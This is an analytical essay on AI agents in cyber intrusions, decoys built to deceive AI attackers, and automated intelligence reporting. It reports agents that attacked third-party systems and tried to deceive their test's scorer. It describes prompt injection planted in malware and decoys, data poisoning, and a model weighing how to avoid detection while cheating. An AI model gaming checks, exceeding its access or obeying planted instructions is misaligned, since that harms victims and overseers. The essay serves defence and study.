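| Outside sandbox that served as the agents' base | A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Harm to another victim of the same agents |
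| Account that stored tools and stolen data | A user of another online service | Harm to somebody whose credentials had leaked |
| Hugging Face accounts that the agents had taken over | Hugging Face's own users | Loss of innocent users' work |
| Public datasets that carried commands | Hosted by Hugging Face | Damage to its own platform |
| Public web services that relayed messages | Various companies | Disruption for their other users |

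The name of the outside sandbox could also have misled investigators. Dubach explains that an unknown third party had set up the sandbox and named it CyberGym, after an existing security test. A hurried investigator might have blamed the test's maintainers.

A more careful system might have traced the attack to OpenAI, because the address of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. But the same address would have appeared if a foreign service had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there. Destroying the server would also have destroyed the message board, which later became one of the two main sources for the independent investigation.

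Schneier says the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that it had. A government that retaliated during that week would have been acting on a guess. Waiting would have carried little risk, because Hugging Face had already cut the agents off.

Automatic action on a defender's own network also needs limits. Tech Trenches describes OpenSec, a February 2026 study in which AI models responded to simulated incidents while an adversary planted misleading instructions. GPT-5.2 acted to contain the threat in every episode. It identified the real threat but also acted against harmless targets, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Newer models may show more restraint.

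### A contest without a planned deception

The main target of the agents' attempted deception was the automatic scorer of their own test. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The incident involved no rival state and no planned campaign to deceive Hugging Face. The agents also showed some restraint. Forlini reports that they sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

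A hostile service would probably have tried to erase the logs on the outside sandbox, which Hugging Face needed to reconstruct the intrusion. It could also have left another country's tools behind, or written false material for the defender's analysis agents to read. Tech Trenches cites an early example of such false material, malware from 2025 that contained an instruction for any AI model examining it to report the file as clean. Check Point Research tested two models, and both ignored the instruction. The internet company Cloudflare later tested seven models and found that subtler deception worked, but that very heavy repetition made some models suspicious.

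The case is also weak evidence of how often agents will behave this way, as Dubach cautions, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and some of the tasks were impossible. It is better evidence of how such incidents can be investigated, though the conditions were unusually favourable. The victim recovered the attacker's logs, the source admitted responsibility the day after recognising it, and the two compared what they knew. Rival intelligence services would each have kept their half of the evidence secret.

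## Decoys built to deceive AI intruders

Hugging Face may have lost 58 hours because its security systems rated the first signs of the intrusion as minor. A decoy should give a clearer sign, since legitimate users have no reason to touch it. Decoys also let a defender influence what an intruder believes, and an AI agent acts on the text it finds.

### How decoys work on software that reads

The simplest decoy is a honeytoken, a false credential, record or file with no business use. Any interaction with a honeytoken strongly suggests unauthorised activity, according to the first guidance on decoys from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, quoted in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026). A honeypot is a whole simulated service or machine. Defenders place what MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, calls pocket litter inside it: documents, accounts and browser history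 that make it look as if real people use it.

These techniques were developed for human intruders, but an AI agent has a further weakness because it may treat text it reads as an instruction. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system that planted commands for the attacking agent in decoy services to derail its attack. This is prompt injection, which attackers more often use against other people's agents. It works only if the attacker's model obeys, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train and build their systems to resist it.

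Newer designs mostly use ordinary lies. During an attack, AgentSnare adds fake files and services chosen to suit what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives fake responses that build on one another. Training a model to resist these lies is probably harder, because an agent that distrusted all of a server's output could not attack that server.

### Detecting, delaying and learning

Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, summarises the three goals that CISA's guidance gives decoys: exposing intruders, using up their time and resources, and observing them safely to collect intelligence. A decoy that is good for one goal can be poor for another.

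| Purpose | Suitable design | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Something an intruder will try early and nobody else will touch | Legitimate people or programs use it |
| Delaying | Many false leads that are slow to test | The agent tests many leads at once |
| Learning | A realistic, isolated system that holds the intruder's interest | The intruder realises it is false |

Suppose an intruder finds one real key among 99 false ones, cannot tell them apart, and tries them in random order. The first try sets off an alarm 99% of the time, so the false keys are good for detection. They are much less useful for delay, because the intruder tries only about 50 of them on average before reaching the real one, which takes two and a half minutes at three seconds each. That is enough time for an automatic system to block the intruder, but not for a person to respond.

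An intruder looking for one real server among six fakes, each of which takes ten minutes to explore, would be delayed by half an hour on average. An AI agent can avoid the delay by exploring all seven at once, but exploring the fakes still adds to the cost, according to Andy Smith, whose company Tracebit sells decoys, in SC Media UK's *CISA Wants CNI Firms To Use Cyber Decoys*.

Whether a defender should keep decoys secret depends on its goal. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an earlier study of 130 professional security testers, in which those who were merely told that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they could not identify the decoys. A defender who wants to delay intruders might therefore announce that decoys may be present. A defender who wants to study an intruder must avoid raising suspicion, and must also isolate the decoy so that the intruder cannot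 use it to reach real systems. Zorz reports that CISA treats this kind of observation as a later step, for organisations with skilled staff who can manage the legal risks.

A defender can learn which model is driving an AI intruder, and *Say Shibboleth* is about identifying that model. Knowing the model helps predict the agent's behaviour but is weak evidence of who is behind the attack, since many unrelated attackers use the same models.

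### Experiments with AI attackers

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, combined decoys with a way to divert attackers. Before each attack, two Claude agents read a web application's source code, predicted where an attacker would strike, and planned false pages and credentials. During the attack, an ordinary program monitored the visitor. Once the visitor used a decoy or attacked a predicted spot, the program sent all the visitor's later requests to a "shadow", an isolated copy of the application containing a fake secret.

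The applications had serious known flaws, but Roh and colleagues didn't tell either side what the flaws were. The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no decoys | Real application compromised, with decoys |
|---|---|---|
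| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The program typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute. After that, 14 of the 40 attacks and 12 of the 20 succeeded, but against the shadow, where the defence had diverted them and they could do no harm.

The experiment has some important gaps. Each attacker tried each task only once per condition, and the decoys had been developed against Opus on the same 40 tasks. Roh and colleagues did not test whether the program could recognise an intruder who came back under a new address. They also did not test a version that blocked the visitors it identified, which might have protected the real application just as well.

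*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary security. A small language model tried to export protected records from a test server in 60 sessions. In 20 of them, a debugging page leaked the real key, and the model got the records every time. In another 20, the page was removed, and in the last 20, it showed a false key that would cut off anyone who used it. The model got no records in either case. Removing the leak was enough to stop the exports, and the false key added detection, exposing the attacker in 19 of its 20 sessions.

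In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys beside it. The model ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. An intruder with a working route has no reason to explore, so a decoy is more likely to work if it is where the intruder has to look.

The two experiments are compatible because Ghifiardi knew which weakness to remove, whereas the defending agents in Roh's experiment did not know the flaw and so could not have repaired it. Decoys seem most useful against flaws the defender has not found. However, Ghifiardi's models were far weaker than those available to a capable attacker, and better attackers may also look for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the Rouxii agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed telltale signs, and in 19% when they did not. Anyone can compile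 such a list by studying an open-source honeypot's code. Decoys planned for a single application would give an attacker less to study beforehand.

The most impressive figure comes from Booz Allen, a US contractor that sells a deception product called Guile. Sant-Miller's *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* reports that the company cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. Booz Allen gave several AI models and attack programs two hours each in a controlled environment, and compared its strongest configuration with no deception. It does not give the number of runs or the attackers' success rate without deception. For comparison, compromises fell from 26 to 5 in Roh's first experiment, a cut of 81%.

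The figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. The test had a fixed deadline, so delaying an attacker for two hours counted as stopping it, although a real intruder might return the next day. The strongest configuration also connected decoys to controls that cut the attacker off, so some of the benefit may have come from ordinary blocking.

### Amazon's automatic blocking

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs decoys on too large a scale for people to approve each block. Its MadPot system imitates hundreds of services across tens of thousands of internet addresses, and AWS says its sensors observe over 100 million potentially hostile probes a day. Reading each probe for thirty seconds would keep about 35,000 people working at all times.

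MadPot's findings feed Sonaris, which combines them with data about traffic on Amazon's network and automatically blocks hostile scanning within minutes. To measure the effect, AWS keeps two large groups of decoys, one protected by Sonaris and one exposed. AWS reports an 83% reduction in abuse attempts for September 2024. The method is good because the exposed group shows what would have happened without the blocking. But it can't detect legitimate traffic blocked by mistake, since decoys have no legitimate visitors.

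To limit mistaken blocks, AWS uses what it calls guardrail models, which learn normal customer behaviour. AWS says that Sonaris intervenes only when there is high assurance that an interaction is malicious, and adds in a 2025 update that it takes no action when detection is ambiguous. Customers can turn on stricter blocking for their own systems where AWS holds back for fear of disrupting someone. Leaving that choice to customers is sensible, because they know which connections they need and would suffer from a mistake. AWS does not say in either post how often Sonaris blocks legitimate traffic.

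Linking decoys to automatic blocking also lets intruders influence what gets blocked. AWS runs malware captured by MadPot in isolation and notes which internet domains it contacts. AWS explained in January 2026 that it uses this information for automated protection. An attacker who recognised a decoy could send it malware that contacts a hospital's website, hoping to get the hospital onto a block list. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warns that attackers can use decoys in this way to frame innocent parties or flood analysts with false signals. Any such system therefore needs evidence from outside the decoy before it blocks an address that other people use.

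### Government support

US policy now endorses automated deception. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors", according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA's guidance, which followed in September, is meant to suit organisations with little money or staff and uses a medium-sized water utility as its worked example. But Zeltser (2026), a security practitioner, reports in the essay *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* never having seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy require deception.

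Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials of decoys with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, and published its mostly qualitative findings in December 2025. Participants saw value in decoys, particularly for detecting new threats, but ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports a lack of outcome-based measures. The NCSC also found that badly configured decoys can miss intruders, create a false sense of security or give attackers a way in. About 90% of organisations preferred not to reveal that they used decoys, which may reduce their deterrent effect.

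The NCSC hopes to see at least two million honeytokens deployed, along with about 200,000 simple decoys in cloud systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Nobody can review two million decoys one at a time, so people would have to approve the types of decoy and the rules for placing them.

### What a person should approve

Most of this approval can happen before an intruder arrives. In Roh's experiment, the agents planned the decoys for a typical application in 7 to 16 minutes, for about two dollars, and the plan then stayed fixed. A person could have spent a day reading the plan without giving an attacker any advantage, provided the application was not yet online.

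Roh and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model invented more decoys during the attack, leaving no time for a person to review them. This version allowed one compromise by Opus instead of five, but it also had stricter rules for identifying attackers, and the difference could be due to chance. There is therefore little evidence so far that decoys invented during an attack justify giving up human review. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025) nonetheless argue that the real potential lies in autonomous deception systems that improve themselves.

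**Which true information may the decoy contain?** Convincing pocket litter includes real names, formats and habits. The Air Ministry faced the same choice when it cut valuable details from the double agents' messages. A shadow is a working copy of the real application, so an intruder who breaks into it learns that the attack works and can use it against every other organisation that runs the same software. Somebody who knows those other users should decide whether watching the intruder is worth that risk. The defender also has to replace any customer data in the copy.

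Decoys are usually meant to mislead only intruders, but other people's software may read them too. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a false key it found, and lost its access. The cut-off was narrow and expired after fifteen minutes, so the mistake did little harm. Roh's program, by contrast, never moves a visitor back from the shadow, so a customer sent there by mistake could go on placing orders that nobody would receive. Decoy documents can mislead more people. If a listed company plants a false merger plan and a thief publishes it, investors may trade on it, so the company's lawyers should review such a decoy before it is used.

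**May a decoy act on the intruder's systems?** A false file on the defender's server does not affect the intruder's systems, but planted text could lead an attacking agent to delete its files or open a connection back to the defender. The agent's computer may belong to another victim, as the outside sandbox did in the Hugging Face case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but has no general exemption for victims who strike back. The March strategy offers private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports, but it does not change the law. Any effect outside the defender's network should require approval first, like any other counterattack.

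Each decoy needs an expiry date and someone responsible for removing it, because as software changes, an old decoy may stop raising alarms or give intruders a way in. Removing a decoy doesn't delete the copies that intruders have already taken, so a false file may circulate for years after the people who wrote it have moved to other jobs.

### How a false file returns to its author

AI intruders can already be fooled into reporting planted secrets as genuine. ARTEX did so in 30 of its 110 valid runs against decoys. In 20 of those 30 runs it had no working attack, so its operator would have received a false report of success. Five of the 30 reports correctly labelled one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so stronger models may be harder to fool, although the two attackers also had different instructions and ways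 of reporting.

No public case documents the whole journey, and the following example is invented.

1. Country A's counterintelligence service plants a false memo on a defence ministry server. It says that Country C is secretly buying 40 anti-ship missiles. The service wants to see whether Country B, which it suspects of spying on the ministry, reacts.
2. B's AI agent copies the memo and reports it as genuine.
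3. A dishonest contractor in B removes the ministry's letterhead and sells the memo to a data broker.
4. A's collection software buys the broker's files because they mention C. It also intercepts a report in which B's analysts repeat the claim.
5. A's analysts, who have never heard of the decoy, now have what look like two separate sources for the missile sale.

Suppose the analysts had thought the sale 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9, and consider each source four times as likely to appear if the sale is real. If they treat the sources as independent,

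odds after n sources = (1/9) × 4^n.

One source raises the probability that C is buying missiles to 31%, two raise it to 64%, and three would raise it to 88%. The correct figure is still 10%, however many copies of the memo turn up, because A would have planted it either way.

### The register and why a spy would want it

A's services could prevent the error by keeping a register of their own decoys and checking incoming material against it before any report leaves the pipeline.

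| Entry in the register | In the example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the file | A code computed from the memo's exact contents | Unaltered copies |
| Invented details | A contract number and an official who does not exist | Edited or translated copies |
| The false claim | C is buying 40 anti-ship missiles | Summaries that omit the details |
| Place and date of planting | Ministry server, 3 March | The route the copy took |
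| Responsible officer | The person who approved the decoy | Cases that software cannot settle |

The fingerprint alone would fail here, because removing the letterhead changes it. B's analysts may also have dropped the contract number, which leaves only the claim to match. Matching claims is less exact and will sometimes flag true reports, since C might really be buying missiles. A match should therefore be an exception referral, in which the software holds the report and calls the responsible officer, who checks whether the information could have come from the decoy. The entry has to be kept after the decoy is retired, because stolen copies can resurface later.

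A register like this would be very valuable to an opponent. For example, if B has stolen 1,000 files from A and 900 are false, B may reasonably ignore them all. With the register, B could discard the 900 and trust the remaining 100. B would also learn what A wants others to believe. If A did not notice that the register had been stolen, B could pretend to be fooled and mislead A about which deceptions were working.

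A secret label in the decoys would avoid the need for a complete list. Every invented contract number could have sixteen characters, with the last eight computed from the first eight using a secret key. Anyone with the key could recognise a decoy, while the number would look random to everyone else. With sixteen possible characters in each position, a genuine number would pass the test by chance about once in 4.3 billion. If A's software checked ten million numbers a day, it would produce roughly one false match every fourteen months. But real contract numbers would have to look equally random, and the label is lost when somebody summarises the document without the number. Stealing the key, which is much smaller than a register, would also expose every labelled decoy at once.

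Analysts do not need to see the register or the key. A separate system can check their material and tell them only that a report is on hold. A disloyal analyst could still learn from this by submitting stolen files one by one and noting which ones the system held. The service can limit how many checks each analyst may run and have someone audit a random sample of those checks.

The register would still miss decoys planted by others. If companies follow CISA's advice, A's collectors will eventually pick up false files that A's own companies wrote. Most will be fake credentials, which no analyst would mistake for news about another country, but some will be documents. Asking companies and allied services to register their decoys would catch more of these files, but many more people would then know that the register exists and how to reach it.

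## Intelligence reports produced without human analysts

Checking reports against a register of decoys catches errors only if the check happens before the reports go out. Some intelligence products now reach their readers without any analyst working on them. The clearest public example comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that "no human hands" took part in some of its products. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, NGA surrounds each of these products with a template that reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence).

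### The machine-generated label

The template includes a matrix showing whether software examined the image, sent out the product, or both. This matters because a person may still have looked at the image if software only sent out the product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to have this information so that they could ask more questions.

NGA would not release the label's full text. The public descriptions cover the machine's role, not its reliability. A reader deciding whether to act would also want to know which model identified the object, how often that model is wrong about similar images, and whether other evidence supports the finding. The model's name matters because two reports may appear to confirm each other when the same model has misread the same kind of shed in two photographs. The label can also disappear when somebody copies the finding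 into another document.

NGA reviews models through an accreditation programme, which began as a pilot in August 2024. The aim is a common standard for models that recognise objects in images, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. NGA says it assesses how a programme develops and tests its models. The agency has written formal criteria and a standard model card, a short document that typically describes a model's purpose, training and limits. MeriTalk reports that NGA accredited two models in 2025, one from its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence agency. In May 2026 NGA invited companies to submit models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

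Accreditation is a rule review, so people have time to do it properly. But a model's accuracy depends partly on conditions that reviewers cannot control. Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Newer models are probably better, but readers still need the error rate for the kind of image in the report, which a "machine-generated" label does not include.

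Whitworth accepted that a person may need to double-check the model on subjects such as targeting, warning and safe navigation. This would be an exception referral triggered by the report's subject. But a report's subject can change after it is written. For example, a note about a ship's cargo is routine until a commander decides to stop the ship.

### AI in the CIA's reports

The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" to help with written assessments. Deputy director Michael Ellis said on 9 April 2026 that the AI would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reports that the agency had over 300 AI projects in 2025 and expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

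Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and a busy official may read nothing else. When a machine drafts them, the analyst who edits the draft starts from the machine's selection of what is important. This makes automation bias hard to notice, because the draft may omit the best evidence against its conclusion even if every sentence in it is true.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and says it may be the first report written with no human involvement. This difference matters because a person may have checked a report that AI generated. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has since said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free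 approach.

Some people in the CIA would like AI to do much more. In *Emergent Intelligence*, written for the CIA's journal but not on the agency's behalf, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) foresee AI that combines sources and synthesises new data "to fill gaps". Such data could be useful for exploring scenarios, but it would be dangerous in an intelligence file unless it carried a mark that survived copying, because a later reader could mistake an estimate for something a source had reported.

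*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign missile site, so they rely on officers to observe it and make sense of what they see. An analyst who relies on an AI model delegates part of that work again, and the decision-maker may not know this.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military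 to Board a Chinese Ship*, the chatbot drew on classified and open material and produced a false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command.

Military aircraft were in the air and armed teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

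US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so the public account depends on CNN's sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered the error. This looks like a misreading, since CNN describes that analyst as the person who put the report together.

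The report looked like any other, and because it had a human author, readers had reason to believe a person had reached its conclusion. A label like NGA's would have helped only if the analyst or the software had recorded the chatbot's part in the analysis. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

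The late review worked partly because a boarding takes time to prepare. Officials would not have had that time if the report had gone straight to an automated weapon. It also helped that they checked the material behind the finished text, which anyone earlier in the chain could have done.

### RYAN, the KGB's warning programme

An intelligence service can also mislead itself by rewarding alarming reports. In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, launched a programme to detect Western preparations for a nuclear attack. It was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

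RYAN included a computer model, which a US presidential advisory board described in a 1990 study released in 2015. The model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered 60% safe and anything below 40% dangerous, because they feared that a much stronger United States might strike first. By 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45%.

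KGB officers abroad meanwhile watched for physical signs of an attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of the officers' instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Headquarters told the London officers to watch the price paid for donated blood, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid. According to Gordievsky, officers who did not believe an attack was coming still reported alarming signs because headquarters expected them. Headquarters saw these reports as a reason for more concern and asked for further reports.

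Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The advisory board concluded that they were genuinely worried by Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Using archives from former Soviet allies, the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the leaders did not expect an imminent attack and that the KGB was still building RYAN in 1983. It is also unclear whether the model's figure ever changed a military decision.

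RYAN is therefore weak evidence that automated warning nearly caused a war, but better evidence that a model cannot correct for observers who report what their superiors want to hear, because each doubtful sign enters the system as data. Software that monitored the lights directly would remove the observers' incentive to please their superiors, but an adversary could still deceive it by switching the lights on.

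### How an adversary can mislead automated analysis

An adversary can interfere at several stages. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024) studies altered objects during collection, poisoned data during processing, and attacks on teams of people and AI during analysis. Public evidence is uneven, and most measurements come from commercial models rather than intelligence systems.

An adversary can change how an object looks so that software misidentifies it. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation, writing in The Cipher Brief, gives the example of a pattern on military vehicles that makes a drone classify them as civilian infrastructure, which requires no access to the drone's software. NGA has published no test of its current models against such changes. In the Air Force Times report, based on interviews with Ukrainian drone companies, one practitioner estimates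 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". That estimate concerns ordinary camouflage, which also fools people.

An adversary can poison a model's training data by publishing text in the hope that a developer will train on it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number needed was about the same for all four sizes of model they tested, although the largest had trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. The experiment did not establish whether so few documents could teach a model something harder to notice than gibberish, such as playing down one country's military exercises.

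Mass-produced false articles can also mislead a model that searches the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33% of its tests. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year used different questions and found a rate of 5%. The chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Intelligence analysts often ask about such subjects, so the lower rate offers them limited reassurance.

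Open sources can also contain fake videos. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* describes fake footage of attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in early 2026. US Central Command could refute it because it knew the condition of its own ship. Analysts in other countries had to find other evidence. MizarVision, a Chinese company, claims to track US forces using satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A crew can switch off or falsify those signals, so the forces being tracked control some of the evidence.

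A target of intelligence collection can plant documents with hidden instructions to manipulate the collector's analysis software. Defenders use the same technique, called prompt injection, against AI intruders. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that hidden instructions succeeded in 23.6% of tests of its browser agent without new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model. Even 1% may be too high when the adversary chooses how many documents to plant. At that rate, 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a safeguard that stops one document would probably stop others like it.

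An intruder could also change the material inside an agency's own system. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026) describes a break-in at an unclassified system where CIA and other US analysts study open sources. The attackers are believed to have used ARTEX, the AI attack framework from the decoy experiments. Officials said they had resolved the disruption and that classified systems were unaffected. The attackers' identity and what they took, if anything, remain unknown. No public evidence shows that they altered anything, but an inquiry would need to check for changes as well as theft.

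### Three reports or one

The method used for the planted missile memo can also compare copied reports with independent ones. The table again starts from a 10% chance that a claim is true, or odds of 1 to 9, but each report is now five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

| What the analyst has | Odds multiply by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 125 | 93% |
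| Three copies of one report | 5 | 36% |
| Any number of reports that the adversary would plant either way | 1 | 10% |

Usually nobody knows whether an adversary planted a report. Suppose a claim initially has a 10% chance of being true. Without deception, a report supporting it would appear 50% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, a ratio of five to one. The report would then raise the chance that the claim is true to 36%. If there is also a 10% chance that an adversary planted the report regardless of the truth, these figures become 55% and 19%, the ratio drops to 2.9, and the report raises the chance to only 24%. If the chance of a plant is 50%, the result is 13%.

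An intelligence report is persuasive only because it would rarely appear if its claim were false. A deceiver can cause a report to appear for a false claim, so a modest suspicion of deception removes much of the report's value.

Software can easily remove identical copies, but language models can rewrite one false report in a hundred styles. Treating every similar report as a copy would cause the opposite error. Three independent reports would count as one, and the analyst would put the chance at 36% when it should be 93%. An adversary preparing an attack would benefit if analysts dismissed genuine warnings as repetitions.

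### Vetting AI systems like insiders

Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, proposes that intelligence agencies vet their AI systems much as they vet their staff. Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, a US military college, is concerned with systems that have trusted access, some freedom to act, and influence over what analysts see. Such a system can distort a judgement by ranking some reports highly and leaving others out, even if it steals nothing.

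Graves compares this position with that of Kim Philby, who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 while spying for Moscow. Philby helped decide what information about the Soviet Union meant. The comparison holds even if the software has no motive. No traitor was involved when Israel failed to foresee the attack of October 1973, but analysts discounted the warnings they had because of an assumption they trusted.

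Under the proposal, an officer with counterintelligence experience and some technical knowledge would work inside the agency rather than for the vendor. The officer would

- record which AI agents used which data and which reports they helped to shape;
- compare their behaviour in routine and high-stakes work;
- vet each model again when it changes, when researchers discover a new kind of failure, or when the threat changes;
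- identify which judgements to reopen if a model proves unreliable.

The last task is the most original part. A company can repair its model, but it does not know which assessments the faulty version influenced or what officials did with them.

Graves treats an ordinary invented answer as an accuracy problem, outside the proposed officer's main concern. By that definition, the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship would also fall outside it. But the same records would have been useful in that case, because officials could have used them to find every other report the chatbot had helped write.

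The staff time needed depends on how many systems an agency vets. Suppose it vets 300 AI projects four times a year and spends 80 hours on each review. That comes to 96,000 hours, or about 53 officers working 1,800 hours a year. If only 30 of the projects influence intelligence judgements, about five officers would be enough. The hours are invented, but an agency could probably staff the programme if it left out tools that book travel or correct spelling. It would have to revisit that choice whenever staff found a new use for a tool.

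Access to vendors' models is a harder problem. Graves relies partly on an Anthropic method that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. When one model cheated on a training task, the method indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. An agency can use such a method on a commercial model only if the vendor provides access to the model's internals or runs the test itself.

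The CIA also wants several vendors so that no single company can constrain its work, which means it must negotiate access with each one. Political disputes can also interfere. Defense One reported in April 2026 that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after a disagreement over surveillance and autonomous weapons. An agency could inspect an open model without permission, but it would need its own specialists. To investigate an old report, it would also need a copy of the model version that helped write the report.

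Treating software as an insider has further weaknesses. A vendor can replace a model overnight, between checks, leaving the old clearance attached to a different system, which cannot happen with a human officer. Thousands of copies of a model can also make the same mistake in every office at once, whereas Philby could work in only one place at a time. Most importantly, a sound model can still repeat a lie it reads, so an officer who vetted it after it had summarised a decoy would find nothing wrong.

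Software has one great advantage in vetting, because an officer can repeat a test exactly, whereas a human analyst would remember the first attempt. The officer could give copies of a model the same file a thousand times, with and without a planted document, and compare the conclusions. Such tests would be more useful than an occasional certificate, provided that the model cannot easily tell them from real work.

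### Release review, source tracing or recall

An agency can try to control a false report while staff and software are writing it, before it leaves the agency, or after it has gone out. The controls at these three stages fail in different ways. Source tracing links each statement in a report to the original item and records how the agency obtained that item and which models handled it.

| Control | What it can prevent | What defeats it |
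|---|---|---|
| Release review | The first action based on a false report | The reviewer sees only a convincing summary |
| Source tracing | Copies counting as separate evidence, and claims with no source | The original is a decoy, or the record is incomplete |
| Recall | Further use of a report already known to be false | Somebody has already acted, or nobody knows who used the report |

Release review is the only one of the three that can stop a report after every earlier step has failed. But it can become a formality, because a reviewer has little reason to doubt a well-formatted page about nuclear components. If reviewers had been required to open the cargo record behind the claim, they might have caught the Chinese ship error much earlier.

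Agencies are slow to recall flawed intelligence reports, and the recalls are often incomplete. In February 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 products that an advisory board had identified while reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade (CIA, 2026). The complaint concerned political bias rather than AI, but the delay is a warning for automated reporting too, since officials may have used some of the reports for years.

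A warning about a bad source may not reach the people using that source's reports. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that an Iraqi source had fabricated information. A US commission found in 2005 that the agency had not recalled the source's earlier reports, which contributed to a national estimate in October 2002 and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in 2003.

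Source tracing gives the most control because the other two depend on it. It gives the release reviewer something to check besides the summary, and it lets an agency find every later report that relied on a bad source or a faulty model. Software can record sources as fast as reports are produced and hold any report whose main claim cannot be traced to original material. Tracing alone cannot establish that the contents of a genuine stolen file are true, so a person should still review reports that could lead to an attack, an arrest or a boarding, and should be able to delay the action as well as the report.

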